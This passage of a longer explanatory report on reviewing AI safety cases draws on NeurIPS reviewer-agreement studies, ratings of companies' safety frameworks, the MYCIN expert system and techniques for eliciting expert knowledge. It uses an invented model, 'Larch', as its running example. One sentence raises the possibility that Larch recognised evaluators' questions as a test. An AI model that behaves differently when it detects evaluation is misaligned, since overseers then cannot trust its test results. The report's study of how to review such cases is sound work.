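| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
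| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Observed agreement | 74% | 77% |
| Chance agreement | 61% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees agreed on about three papers in four, but most of that agreement was on rejections. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement because they include, as agreements, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers instead of 23%.

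The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the results hardly changed. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to have been a temporary effect of too many papers and too few good reviewers.

#### What the committees disagreed about

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had gone wrong. They received comments on 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that the committees had not really disagreed. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair now thought the other committee was right. The share of split papers falls from 23% to 16% if we count as agreements the decisions that chairs had marked as easily changed.

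The comments described three situations. In borderline cases, one committee was a little more generous. In other cases, both committees knew about a weakness but disagreed about how much it mattered. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that had done much the same thing.

Overlooking a flaw and disagreeing about its seriousness call for different remedies. If a reviewer overlooks the English-only tests in Larch's safety case, a colleague can mention them and the reviewer can see the problem in the test records. But two reviewers who both know about the tests may still disagree about whether Larch is fit for release, and pointing out the flaw again won't help. Both problems occurred at NeurIPS in 2021. Four papers that one committee had accepted were ultimately rejected over what the organisers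 considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees discussed a flaw and disagreed about whether it was fatal.

Reviewers can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the flaws. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but doubted parts of the argument for it, and another reviewer might have reached the same conclusion with different doubts. High agreement on verdicts therefore doesn't show that reviewers would write similar reports.

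Agreement was much weaker when reviewers had to pick out a few problem papers from a large number. In 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers because they left nearly all of them unflagged, but kappa was only 0.11. The organisers blamed uncertainty about what to flag. Screening safety cases for the few that need close study would be a similar task, and high observed agreement would be just as misleading.

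### Ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks

The closest published exercise in AI is the grading of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Each criterion had a checklist and was scored on a seven-level scale from 0 to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

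In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored the frameworks on three of the four subject areas and a second scored the fourth. Two others checked all the scores, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. This is a reasonable way to produce one careful set of scores, but it can't be used to calculate how far independent reviewers agree, because each criterion had only one initial score. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about some scores, such as whether a company has addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). They published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers could judge for themselves.

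Different organisations' ratings of AI companies give some evidence of how far experts agree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments written in the companies' frameworks, whereas the other two also considered things like safety research and model cards, so the gap may not reflect a serious disagreement between experts. Two reviewers of a safety case could differ in the same way if one judged the document and the other judged the system, as METR's reviews showed.

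### What brings reviewers closer together

An obvious explanation for disagreement is that some reviewers are strict and others lenient. Cortes and Lawrence tested it on the 2014 conference, where 1,474 reviewers had given about 6,000 scores. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of that paper

The first part of the score is common to everyone who reviews the paper, the second is the reviewer's leniency across all the papers they mark, and the third is the reviewer's personal view of that paper. The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so leniency accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. With leniency removed, about half of the remaining variation came from judgements about the paper that other reviewers did not share.

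Training everyone to use the scale the same way would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. Training might help more if it changed what reviewers look for, and the difference between Greenwell's two readers suggests that background matters. Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, and planned trials with students and engineers to test whether the list helped people spot faulty arguments. But none of the studies described here measured agreement before and after training, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

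#### Discussion

Discussion clearly helps participants agree. Greenwell's two readers reached a consensus on every fault, and Stelling's group resolved nearly all its differences. It is less clear whether a different pair or group would have reached the same answers.

NeurIPS provides a rough test of whether discussion brings committees closer to a shared view of quality, because reviewers could change their scores after the authors replied and the committee talked. If it did, the scores of two separate committees reviewing the same papers should have become more alike. In 2021, the correlation between them barely rose, from 0.575 to 0.586. On 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts.

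Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) concluded that panel discussion did not improve the reliability of reviews of medical research proposals. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) found that grant reviewers' discussions of how to use the scoring scale affected how much scores varied, both within and between panels. A consensus verdict from one panel of safety reviewers may therefore look more reliable than it is. To measure its reliability, someone would have to give the same safety case to a second panel that had no contact with the first.

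Discussion still helps reviewers pass on facts. Greenwell's readers discovered through discussion that one supposedly fallacious argument was sound, and a NeurIPS committee could learn about a broken proof in the same way.

#### Shared criteria

Written criteria help most when they cover something a reviewer can look up. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.87 on whether the chatbot's answers were grounded in its source documents, but 0.60 on whether the answers were correct. The defeater scores show a similar difference between "Where" and "Why". Reviewers scored both on the same 0-to-2 scale, so sharing a scale doesn't ensure that they agree on how to apply it.

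Criteria can also produce agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Stelling and colleagues asked whether each framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Similarly, two reviewers would easily agree that Larch's safety case reports a test of refusals, but they might well disagree about whether the test was adequate, which is what a regulator would want to know. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the separate qualities of a paper but warn against removing subjective judgement from reviews altogether.

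### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is the extent to which reviewers agree, and correctness is whether their judgement is right. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but if two committees reach opposite verdicts on a paper that has a right verdict, one of them must be wrong. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on 23% of papers, so their error rates must add up to at least 23%, an average of at least 11.5% each. The same arithmetic limits how well a tool can score when researchers mark it against such verdicts.

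Agreement between reviewers does not guarantee that their judgments are sound. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but worthless. Similarly, two chemists reviewing Larch's safety case might check the 990 refusals carefully but never think about languages other than English. Both would approve the release, and kappa would be calculated as if this were agreement like any other, despite their shared oversight. Reviewers with the same training and the same checklist are especially likely to miss the same things.

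Some disagreement is worth keeping among reviewers. Greenwell's two readers found 14 faults between them in the whole-airspace case, and neither found more than ten alone. Two readers with identical habits would have found no more together than either did alone. Cortes and Lawrence similarly say of verdicts that if committees are bound to make mistakes, variation between them can at least stop them from always making the same mistake about the same kind of paper.

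To measure whether reviewers' verdicts are correct, researchers must compare them with something other than reviewers' opinions. Cortes and Lawrence used citations, seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones. Citations are a crude test because they measure influence, not soundness. The accepted papers had also already passed a selection, so there was less difference between them to detect.

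Safety cases have no equivalent of the citation counts that can be used to check reviewers' judgments of papers. A serious accident could show that a reviewer was wrong to accept a safety case, but such accidents are rare, and several years without one would reveal little about whether the argument was sound. A reviewer who wrongly rejected a safety case might never find out, because the company would probably change the system or abandon the release.

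## What did expert systems show about encoding specialists' judgement?

Doctors who treat infections have a problem much like that of safety case reviewers. Specialists disagree about the best treatment, and the outcome is a poor guide to who was right, because a patient can die after good treatment or recover after bad. Medicine nevertheless became a main testing ground for expert systems, programs that reason with rules and facts taken from human specialists. The best documented is MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. Its builders tested it against specialists' opinions three times and published the problems as well as the successes.

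### From DENDRAL to MYCIN

In the mid-1960s, Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of an unknown organic compound from the fragments it broke into inside a laboratory instrument. The Stanford group regarded DENDRAL as the original expert system, as Newell notes in his *Foreword* to the book in which the MYCIN team later collected its papers. Earlier AI researchers had mostly looked for general methods of solving problems. DENDRAL relied instead on a large amount of specialised chemical knowledge, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the same book.

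MYCIN applied the idea to medicine from 1972. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two doctors, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. They went through patients' cases together, and the programmers often stopped the doctors to ask how they had reached a decision. Shortliffe turned the answers into rules and quickly showed the doctors how the program used them, which kept the doctors interested and exposed mistakes early. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and eventually had between 450 and 500, plus about 1,000 facts in tables.

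Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN therefore had to infer which organisms were likely or dangerous enough to treat, and then choose drugs that would work against them without harming the patient.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Each rule had an "if" part and a "then" part. Here are three simplified rules with invented numbers:

- Rule 1: if the patient has serious burns, then there is evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.
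- Rule 2: if the patient has weak immune defences, then there is evidence (0.4) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.
- Rule 3: if the patient's white cell count is very low, then the patient has weak immune defences (1.0).

MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion, a method called backward chaining. To decide whether *Pseudomonas* was a likely cause, it collected the rules that ended in *Pseudomonas* and checked their conditions. Rule 2 has a condition about the patient's defences, which Rule 3 can determine from the white cell count. No rule supplies the white cell count, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for it. The program therefore requested only facts that some rule could use, and the doctor could usually answer in a word or two.

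Backward chaining also gave MYCIN a simple way to explain its reasoning. If the doctor typed WHY when MYCIN asked for the white cell count, the program displayed Rule 3. A second WHY brought up Rule 2, which depended on the result of Rule 3. Because these were the rules the program was using, a doctor who disagreed could point to the one that was wrong.

#### Adding up the evidence

Cohen and Axline rarely spoke in certainties. They said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, so the team attached a number to each rule, called a certainty factor. It ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and it measured how much more strongly the specialist would believe the conclusion after learning that the conditions held. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them with this formula:

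combined certainty = X + Y × (1 − X)

For a patient with both burns and weak defences, Rule 1 gives a certainty of 0.6 and Rule 2 closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1, so the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result. If the doctor was only half sure that the burns were serious, MYCIN multiplied Rule 1's 0.6 by 0.5 and used 0.3. It ignored any rule whose conditions had a certainty of 0.2 or less, mainly to avoid asking the doctor questions that could hardly affect the result.

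*The Certainty Factor Model* describes this as the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, but the formula treats every rule as independent evidence. Twenty rules worth 0.2 each produce a certainty of 0.99, even if all twenty rest on nearly the same fact. The same problem arises in a safety case if Larch's two defences tend to fail together.

MYCIN also had trouble weighing contrary evidence. It at first totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might give 0.999, and one unfavourable rule at 0.8 would cut that to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold. The team thought this gave a single objection too much power, and in about 1977 it changed the formula so that the same evidence gave 0.99. But some objections to a safety case should have that much power, for example the possibility that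 Larch recognised the chemists' questions as a test. A fixed formula can't distinguish such an objection from one that counts only slightly against the conclusion.

The exact values of the certainty factors mattered less than the team had expected, and less than the content of the rules and how they fitted together. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, reports that William Clancey and Greg Cooper made the certainty factors much coarser and found that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. Specialists needed only four or five levels of strength, about as many as the two reviewers used to grade Google DeepMind's test results.

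The numbers in MYCIN's rules also mixed how likely something was with how much it mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight both because it was likely and because it often kills and resists common antibiotics. A reviewer who rates a flaw in a safety case as "serious" may similarly mean that it is probably real, or that it would matter a great deal if it were.

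### The blinded trial

MYCIN's first two trials covered blood infections. In each, specialists assessed its advice on 15 patients, and the approval rate was about 75%. The team had hoped for at least 90% before letting doctors use the program, but didn't know how well a human specialist would have scored. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it couldn't adequately sense how sick a patient was.

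*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems in a trial on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor who was unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its knowledge of meningitis chose ten past patients from a county hospital, all of them difficult to diagnose. The ten had to include one to three viral cases and at least one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. Yu and colleagues wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment.

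Ten prescribers then treated each case on paper:

- MYCIN, working only from the summaries and with no changes to the program
- five Stanford faculty members who specialised in infectious diseases
- a senior research fellow in the same field
- a hospital resident (a doctor still in training)
- a medical student
- the patient's own doctors, whose actual prescription counted as the tenth.

The human prescribers at Stanford could consult any books they liked and had no time limit.

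Eight specialists from outside Stanford, who had all published on treating meningitis, served as judges. For each case, judges were asked to write down their own treatment, then rate the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a computer. This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber.

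| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patient's own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
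| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, across ten cases. The statistical test shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising when one was a student, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. It is safer to conclude that its prescriptions were about as acceptable as theirs.

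The last column shows why Yu and colleagues needed judges. The patients' own doctors never missed an organism, but they did so by prescribing heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Similarly, a reviewer could avoid missing any flaw in a safety case by raising every conceivable objection.

#### How much the judges disagreed

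In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, re-examined the ratings. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his finding that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges gave 428 acceptable ratings out of 800, so two judges accepting at that rate at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.18, which is lower than the 0.33 and 0.34 of the NeurIPS committees. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight judges agreed on a verdict.

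The difficulty of the cases explains some of the disagreement, and the judges would probably have agreed more on more routine patients. Letsinger found that differences in the judges' strictness explained almost none of the disagreement, and he saw only slight signs of rival schools of thought. Differences in leniency had explained little of the disagreement at NeurIPS either.

In one case, eight judges who knew the same facts disagreed about how much protection was enough. MYCIN recommended penicillin alone for a patient with meningococcal meningitis, and four of the judges had chosen the same treatment. The other four rejected MYCIN's choice because they wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

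Letsinger also found that individual judges were inconsistent. In 15 ratings, a judge rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22, a judge rated identical treatments differently. Some judges had probably reacted to the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

He then scored each judge as a prescriber, using the other judges' ratings. Half of the judges did better than any of the ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. This comparison favours the judges, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own treatment. Even so, whether MYCIN was as good as the specialists depended on which specialists it was compared with.

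### Why hospitals did not use it

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons. A doctor had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or more. Doctors could not enter an important fact until MYCIN asked for it. Most were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, although the MYCIN team had evidence that doctors often chose badly.

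MYCIN's developers stopped work on it in late 1978. Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford, funding to add more medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to new questions. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date.

The team's next program, ONCOCIN, was designed around these lessons. It helped doctors follow written plans for cancer chemotherapy, and a Stanford clinic began using it in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering the patient's details on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. The team also tried a version that let the doctor propose a treatment first and flagged it only if the program's own was significantly better. ONCOCIN's reasoning techniques were similar to MYCIN's, so the main difference was how well it fitted into the doctors' working day.

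### Breadth and upkeep

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine. INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh from the knowledge of the physician Jack Myers, was meant to cover most of internal medicine and included about 500 diseases. For each disease, the program stored a list of findings, with one number for how strongly a finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had that finding.

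In 1982, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a test of INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases the journal had already published. The cases contained 43 confirmed diagnoses, so this trial had correct answers as well as expert opinions. Despite its breadth, INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them, while the patients' own doctors found 28 and the specialists the hospital had invited to discuss the cases found 35. Miller and his colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. It sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and it couldn't reason about how an illness develops over time.

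XCON, the best-known commercial success, had an easier task. Written by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, it checked that customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment included all the necessary parts, and worked out how the parts should fit together. Engineers could tell whether it was right by seeing whether the parts fitted. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

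XCON was hard to maintain. It had fewer than 1,000 rules when Digital began using it in 1980. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year as Digital altered its products, according to a paper published that year by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen. They reported that XCON still worked well but was becoming harder to change. Digital could justify the expense because it had thousands of orders a year, but there are far fewer safety cases to spread such a cost over.

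### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the slow work of getting knowledge out of specialists and into a program. This was harder than the computing, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, describes several reasons why.

The specialists who helped build MYCIN, a medical expert system, found it much easier to criticise its handling of a particular patient than to state a rule in the abstract, and their first attempts at rules were often too general. The team improved the rules by repeatedly running a case, finding the mistake and correcting the rule. It found no way to do without a programmer who understood enough medicine to translate the specialists' knowledge into rules, though methods of interviewing specialists have improved since. The team also considered having a computer read journal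 articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules.

A new rule could also interfere with existing ones. Correcting one patient's treatment might worsen another's, so *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of past cases and rerunning them all after each change.

The team had no tool for combining the views of specialists who thought about a problem in different terms. Its best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. A program built this way gives consistent answers, but its rules reflect only one side of a disagreement that the specialists haven't resolved.

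The rules also left out much of what specialists knew. For example, one of MYCIN's rules excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see that the drug is still worth giving if no other drug will save the child. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that recording this kind of supporting knowledge makes a program easier to understand and modify. When the MYCIN team tried to teach students with the rules, it found that rules good enough for treating patients were not enough for teaching.

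### Brittleness

A program is brittle if it works well on the problems its builders had in mind and fails badly just outside them. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker credit early expert systems with matching human experts on "bounded but challenging" tasks. The programs had little ability to recognise when a problem was outside those bounds.

The computer scientist John McCarthy demonstrated this by entering a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, into MYCIN as having come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted the entry because nobody had written a rule to exclude it, since no doctor would need one. At one stage, MYCIN also had rules for only three kinds of infection and treated every other kind as an infection of the blood, though it notified users that it was doing this.

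Brittleness is especially awkward in a reviewer's tool because, when the program reports no problems, the user can't tell whether the argument is sound or has a flaw that none of the program's rules describe.

### The decline, and a survivor in safety assessment

MYCIN's builders removed its medical rules and offered the remaining program, EMYCIN, to other researchers as a tool for building expert systems. Wyatt, of University College London, says this encouraged widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s. The boom was over by about 1990. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed from 1987, when cheaper machines could match their performance, and many companies found their rules too expensive to maintain. Rule-based programs survived mostly as parts of ordinary business software.

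Derek, an expert system that British researchers developed in the 1980s to predict whether a chemical is toxic, is still used in safety assessment. Its rules describe fragments of molecules that chemists associate with particular kinds of harm. Drug companies now use programs like Derek when they apply for approval of a medicine that contains small amounts of impurities. ICH M7, an international guideline that drug regulators follow, asks for two computer predictions of whether an impurity is likely to cause mutations in bacteria, one from expert rules and one from a statistical model. If neither predicts mutations, the company normally does not have to test the impurity in a laboratory.

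Regulators therefore accept a program's "no problem found" in a licensing decision, but only for one narrow question. There is a standard laboratory test for that question, so researchers can check the programs' predictions against thousands of known results. The second program uses a different method, which makes it less likely that both will miss the same danger. Neither program is used to judge whether the medicine as a whole is safe enough to sell.

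### What carries over to safety cases

*Major Lessons from This Work* lists the kinds of problem that suit a program like MYCIN. Reviewing a safety case fits the list badly:

| What suits a program like MYCIN | Treating meningitis | Reviewing Larch's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible answers, fixed in advance | 120 organisms | Nobody can list every possible defeater |
| One fixed set of facts | A summary of the patient's condition | The developer's answers bring in new facts |
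| Hours of an expert's time at most | One consultation | About four person-months for Google DeepMind's case |
| Narrow knowledge | One branch of medicine | Chemistry, machine learning, testing and how the company works |
| A limited vocabulary | Short answers to set questions | Prose, with terms such as "usable answer" |

A programmer could still write a rule that catches Larch's flaw: if the claim covers users of many languages and the tests cover only one, the evidence does not support the whole claim. The rule would catch the same flaw in every safety case where someone had entered those two facts. It would miss the flaw if a company tested only short conversations but claimed that its model was safe in long ones. A more general rule, that tests should cover everything the claim covers, would apply to both cases. But to use it, a program has to recognise which differences might affect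 whether a model refuses, such as language and length of conversation, and which would not.

Language models change this part of the problem the most. They have picked up a great deal of such background knowledge from their training text, so nobody has to write it down rule by rule. They can also read a safety case as written, which removes the long questioning that put doctors off MYCIN. A model could raise the doubt about English-only tests without anyone telling it to check for gaps in language.

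Replacing rules with a language model makes mistakes harder to trace and correct, however. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could find the rule responsible, see who had written it and change it. A language model can give reasons for an objection, but those reasons are more text from the model and may not reflect how it reached the objection. There is also no single rule to correct when the model is wrong.

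Easier access to knowledge does not supply facts missing from the document. MYCIN could prompt a doctor for a white cell count because one of its rules required it and the doctor could look it up. A language model might produce a question like METR's about Claude Opus 4's training, but someone with access to the company would still have to get the answer.

Specialists' time also remains scarce. The MYCIN team needed specialists first to supply the rules and then to judge the results. Builders who use a language model can skip most of the first job, but they still need reference judgements (expert verdicts or lists of flaws) to score the tool against. In MYCIN's second trial, some judges took more than a year to return their forms. The meningitis trial was quicker because the team cut the task to ten cases and a short checklist, but a safety case is much longer than a summary of one patient.

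## How can a reviewer's judgement be elicited and written down?

Anyone who builds a review tool, whether from rules or from a language model, has to find out what senior reviewers look for and how they decide. This is called knowledge elicitation. It was the slow part of building expert systems, which Feigenbaum called the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", and psychologists have since learned a lot about why it was slow.

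### Why experts struggle to explain their decisions

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find them. A senior reviewer might feel uneasy about Larch's 990 refusals and need an hour to work out why.

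A reviewer who explains her judgement fluently but wrongly is worse for a tool builder than one who knows she can't yet explain it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people often give wrong explanations of their own judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

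Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation come up with a plausible theory of why anybody would make such a choice, without observing their own reasoning at all. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by asking participants to read a job applicant's file in which five facts varied, such as whether she had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the facts' real effects for intelligence, but only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for likeability, sympathy and flexibility. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect the ratings and were about as accurate on all four, so having made the judgement gave participants no advantage in explaining it.

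Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers did somewhat better, and could say at least roughly how heavily they relied on each piece of information. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training, because both professions teach explicit rules about what should count. If they are right, a reviewer's account will be most reliable on what her textbooks teach, such as checking whether the evidence covers the claim, and least reliable on what she has learned from experience, which a tool builder can't get from a manual.

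None of this shows that experts' explanations are usually wrong. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would get their explanations wrong, although they admit that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' accounts. Their article was cited more than it was followed up, and according to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, no experimental research programme was continuing the work almost thirty years later. Wilson has kept to the main point, and in *Self-Knowledge* he and Dunn say that people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they want to suppress unwelcome thoughts.

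The best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which argued that the problem lay in the questions. People can report what they are attending to, either at the time or immediately afterwards. In many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers questioned people too late, or asked about something that had never been in their minds, such as why they had behaved differently from another group. Participants had no memory to consult, so they guessed. This suggests asking a reviewer what she is thinking now, or what she thought on a particular occasion, and being wary of her answer to "How do you judge a safety case?"

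### Four techniques

#### Thinking aloud

The reviewer first practises on a short, unrelated argument until she is used to talking while she reads. She then reads Larch's safety case and says whatever comes into her head. The interviewer doesn't ask for reasons and speaks only to remind her to keep talking. Afterwards, an analyst divides the transcript into small steps (a question, a comparison, a doubt) and looks for patterns across documents and reviewers. The transcript might show, for example, that she reads "990 of 1,000", turns back to the top claim, mutters "worldwide" and only then looks for which languages the test covered. That sequence is more useful to a tool builder than general advice to check coverage, because it shows what prompted the check.

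The ban on asking for reasons comes from Ericsson and Simon's account of how such reports arise. Saying a thought that is already in words takes little extra effort. Explaining a motive, or reporting only thoughts of a certain kind, requires the reviewer to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change how she does the task.

Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated their rule before placing each card in a pile, and the card went where they had said in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards is much simpler than reviewing a safety case.

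Omissions are a bigger problem than errors when people think aloud. Steps that a person has repeated many times become automatic, and she stops reporting them. Chess grandmasters tend not to mention the observations that lead them straight to a move, and people who are struggling with a hard problem stop talking. The transcript is therefore likely to leave out the most where the reviewer is most expert and where she is working hardest. Transcripts are also slow to produce and analyse. When the psychologists Mike Burton and Nigel Shadbolt compared elicitation techniques in the late 1980s, thinking aloud took longer than interviews and sorting tasks and yielded less.

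#### The critical decision method

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed this technique with colleagues in the 1980s. It is an interview about one real and difficult case, and it goes over the same events several times:

1. The reviewer picks a safety case in which her experience made a difference, perhaps one that colleagues were ready to accept and she was not.
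2. She tells the story without interruption.
3. She and the interviewer put the events on a timeline and mark each point at which her view changed or she could have acted differently.
4. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what it reminded her of, what she expected to happen next and what else she considered.
5. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she still have objected if the company had tested in three languages? What would a new reviewer have missed?

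Suppose she says she distrusted a filter's results because the company had written its own harmful answers. The fifth step can show how far that doubt extends. If she would have accepted the company's answers had outsiders chosen a sample of them, her concern is about who chose the answers rather than who wrote them, and a tool should check who chose them.

The best-known evidence comes from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it. The nurses tended to call this intuition, but when asked about particular babies, they described specific signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

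Ericsson and Simon's argument supports asking a reviewer about a single episode rather than asking for a general theory. But it also counts against the method, because a reviewer who describes a case from two years ago may fill gaps in her memory with what she now thinks she must have noticed. An interviewer can reduce this risk by choosing a recent case and keeping the reviewer's original notes at hand.

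#### The repertory grid

The repertory grid is useful when a reviewer can tell good safety cases from bad ones but can't put the difference into words. George Kelly, an American psychologist, devised it in the 1950s to study how people see others in their lives.

The interviewer gives the reviewer three safety cases she knows and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. She might reply that two writers reported their failed tests and the third reported only successes. This gives a scale with "reports only successes" at one end and "reports failures" at the other. The interviewer repeats the question with other sets of three until she runs out of new answers. She then rates every safety case on every scale, including one for her overall verdict. Here is a small invented grid:

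| Scale (1 to 5) | Larch | Alder | Rowan | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only successes (1) to reports failures (5) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tests narrower than the claim (1) to as broad as the claim (5) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Untidy diagram (1) to tidy diagram (5) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Would reject (1) to would accept (5) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The reviewer's verdicts exactly match her ratings of how well the documents report failures. Four documents are too few to prove anything, but the interviewer can now ask whether she treats openness about failures as a sign that the rest of a document is honest. She may do this without ever having put it into words.

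In the 1980s, John Boose of Boeing wrote a program that conducted these interviews, and he reported that experts could use it to produce a small working expert system in a few hours. The technique suited problems that involve choosing among known options, but it was much less useful when the expert had to construct something new, such as an original defeater.

Comparing grids can also show why two reviewers disagree. Mildred Shaw and Brian Gaines (1989) compared experts' grids and found that some used the same word for different distinctions, while others used different words for the same one. If one reviewer rates Larch's evidence "weak" and another rates it "adequate", they may mean different things by those words, which is worth checking before treating the ratings as a disagreement about Larch.

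#### Inferring weights from past verdicts

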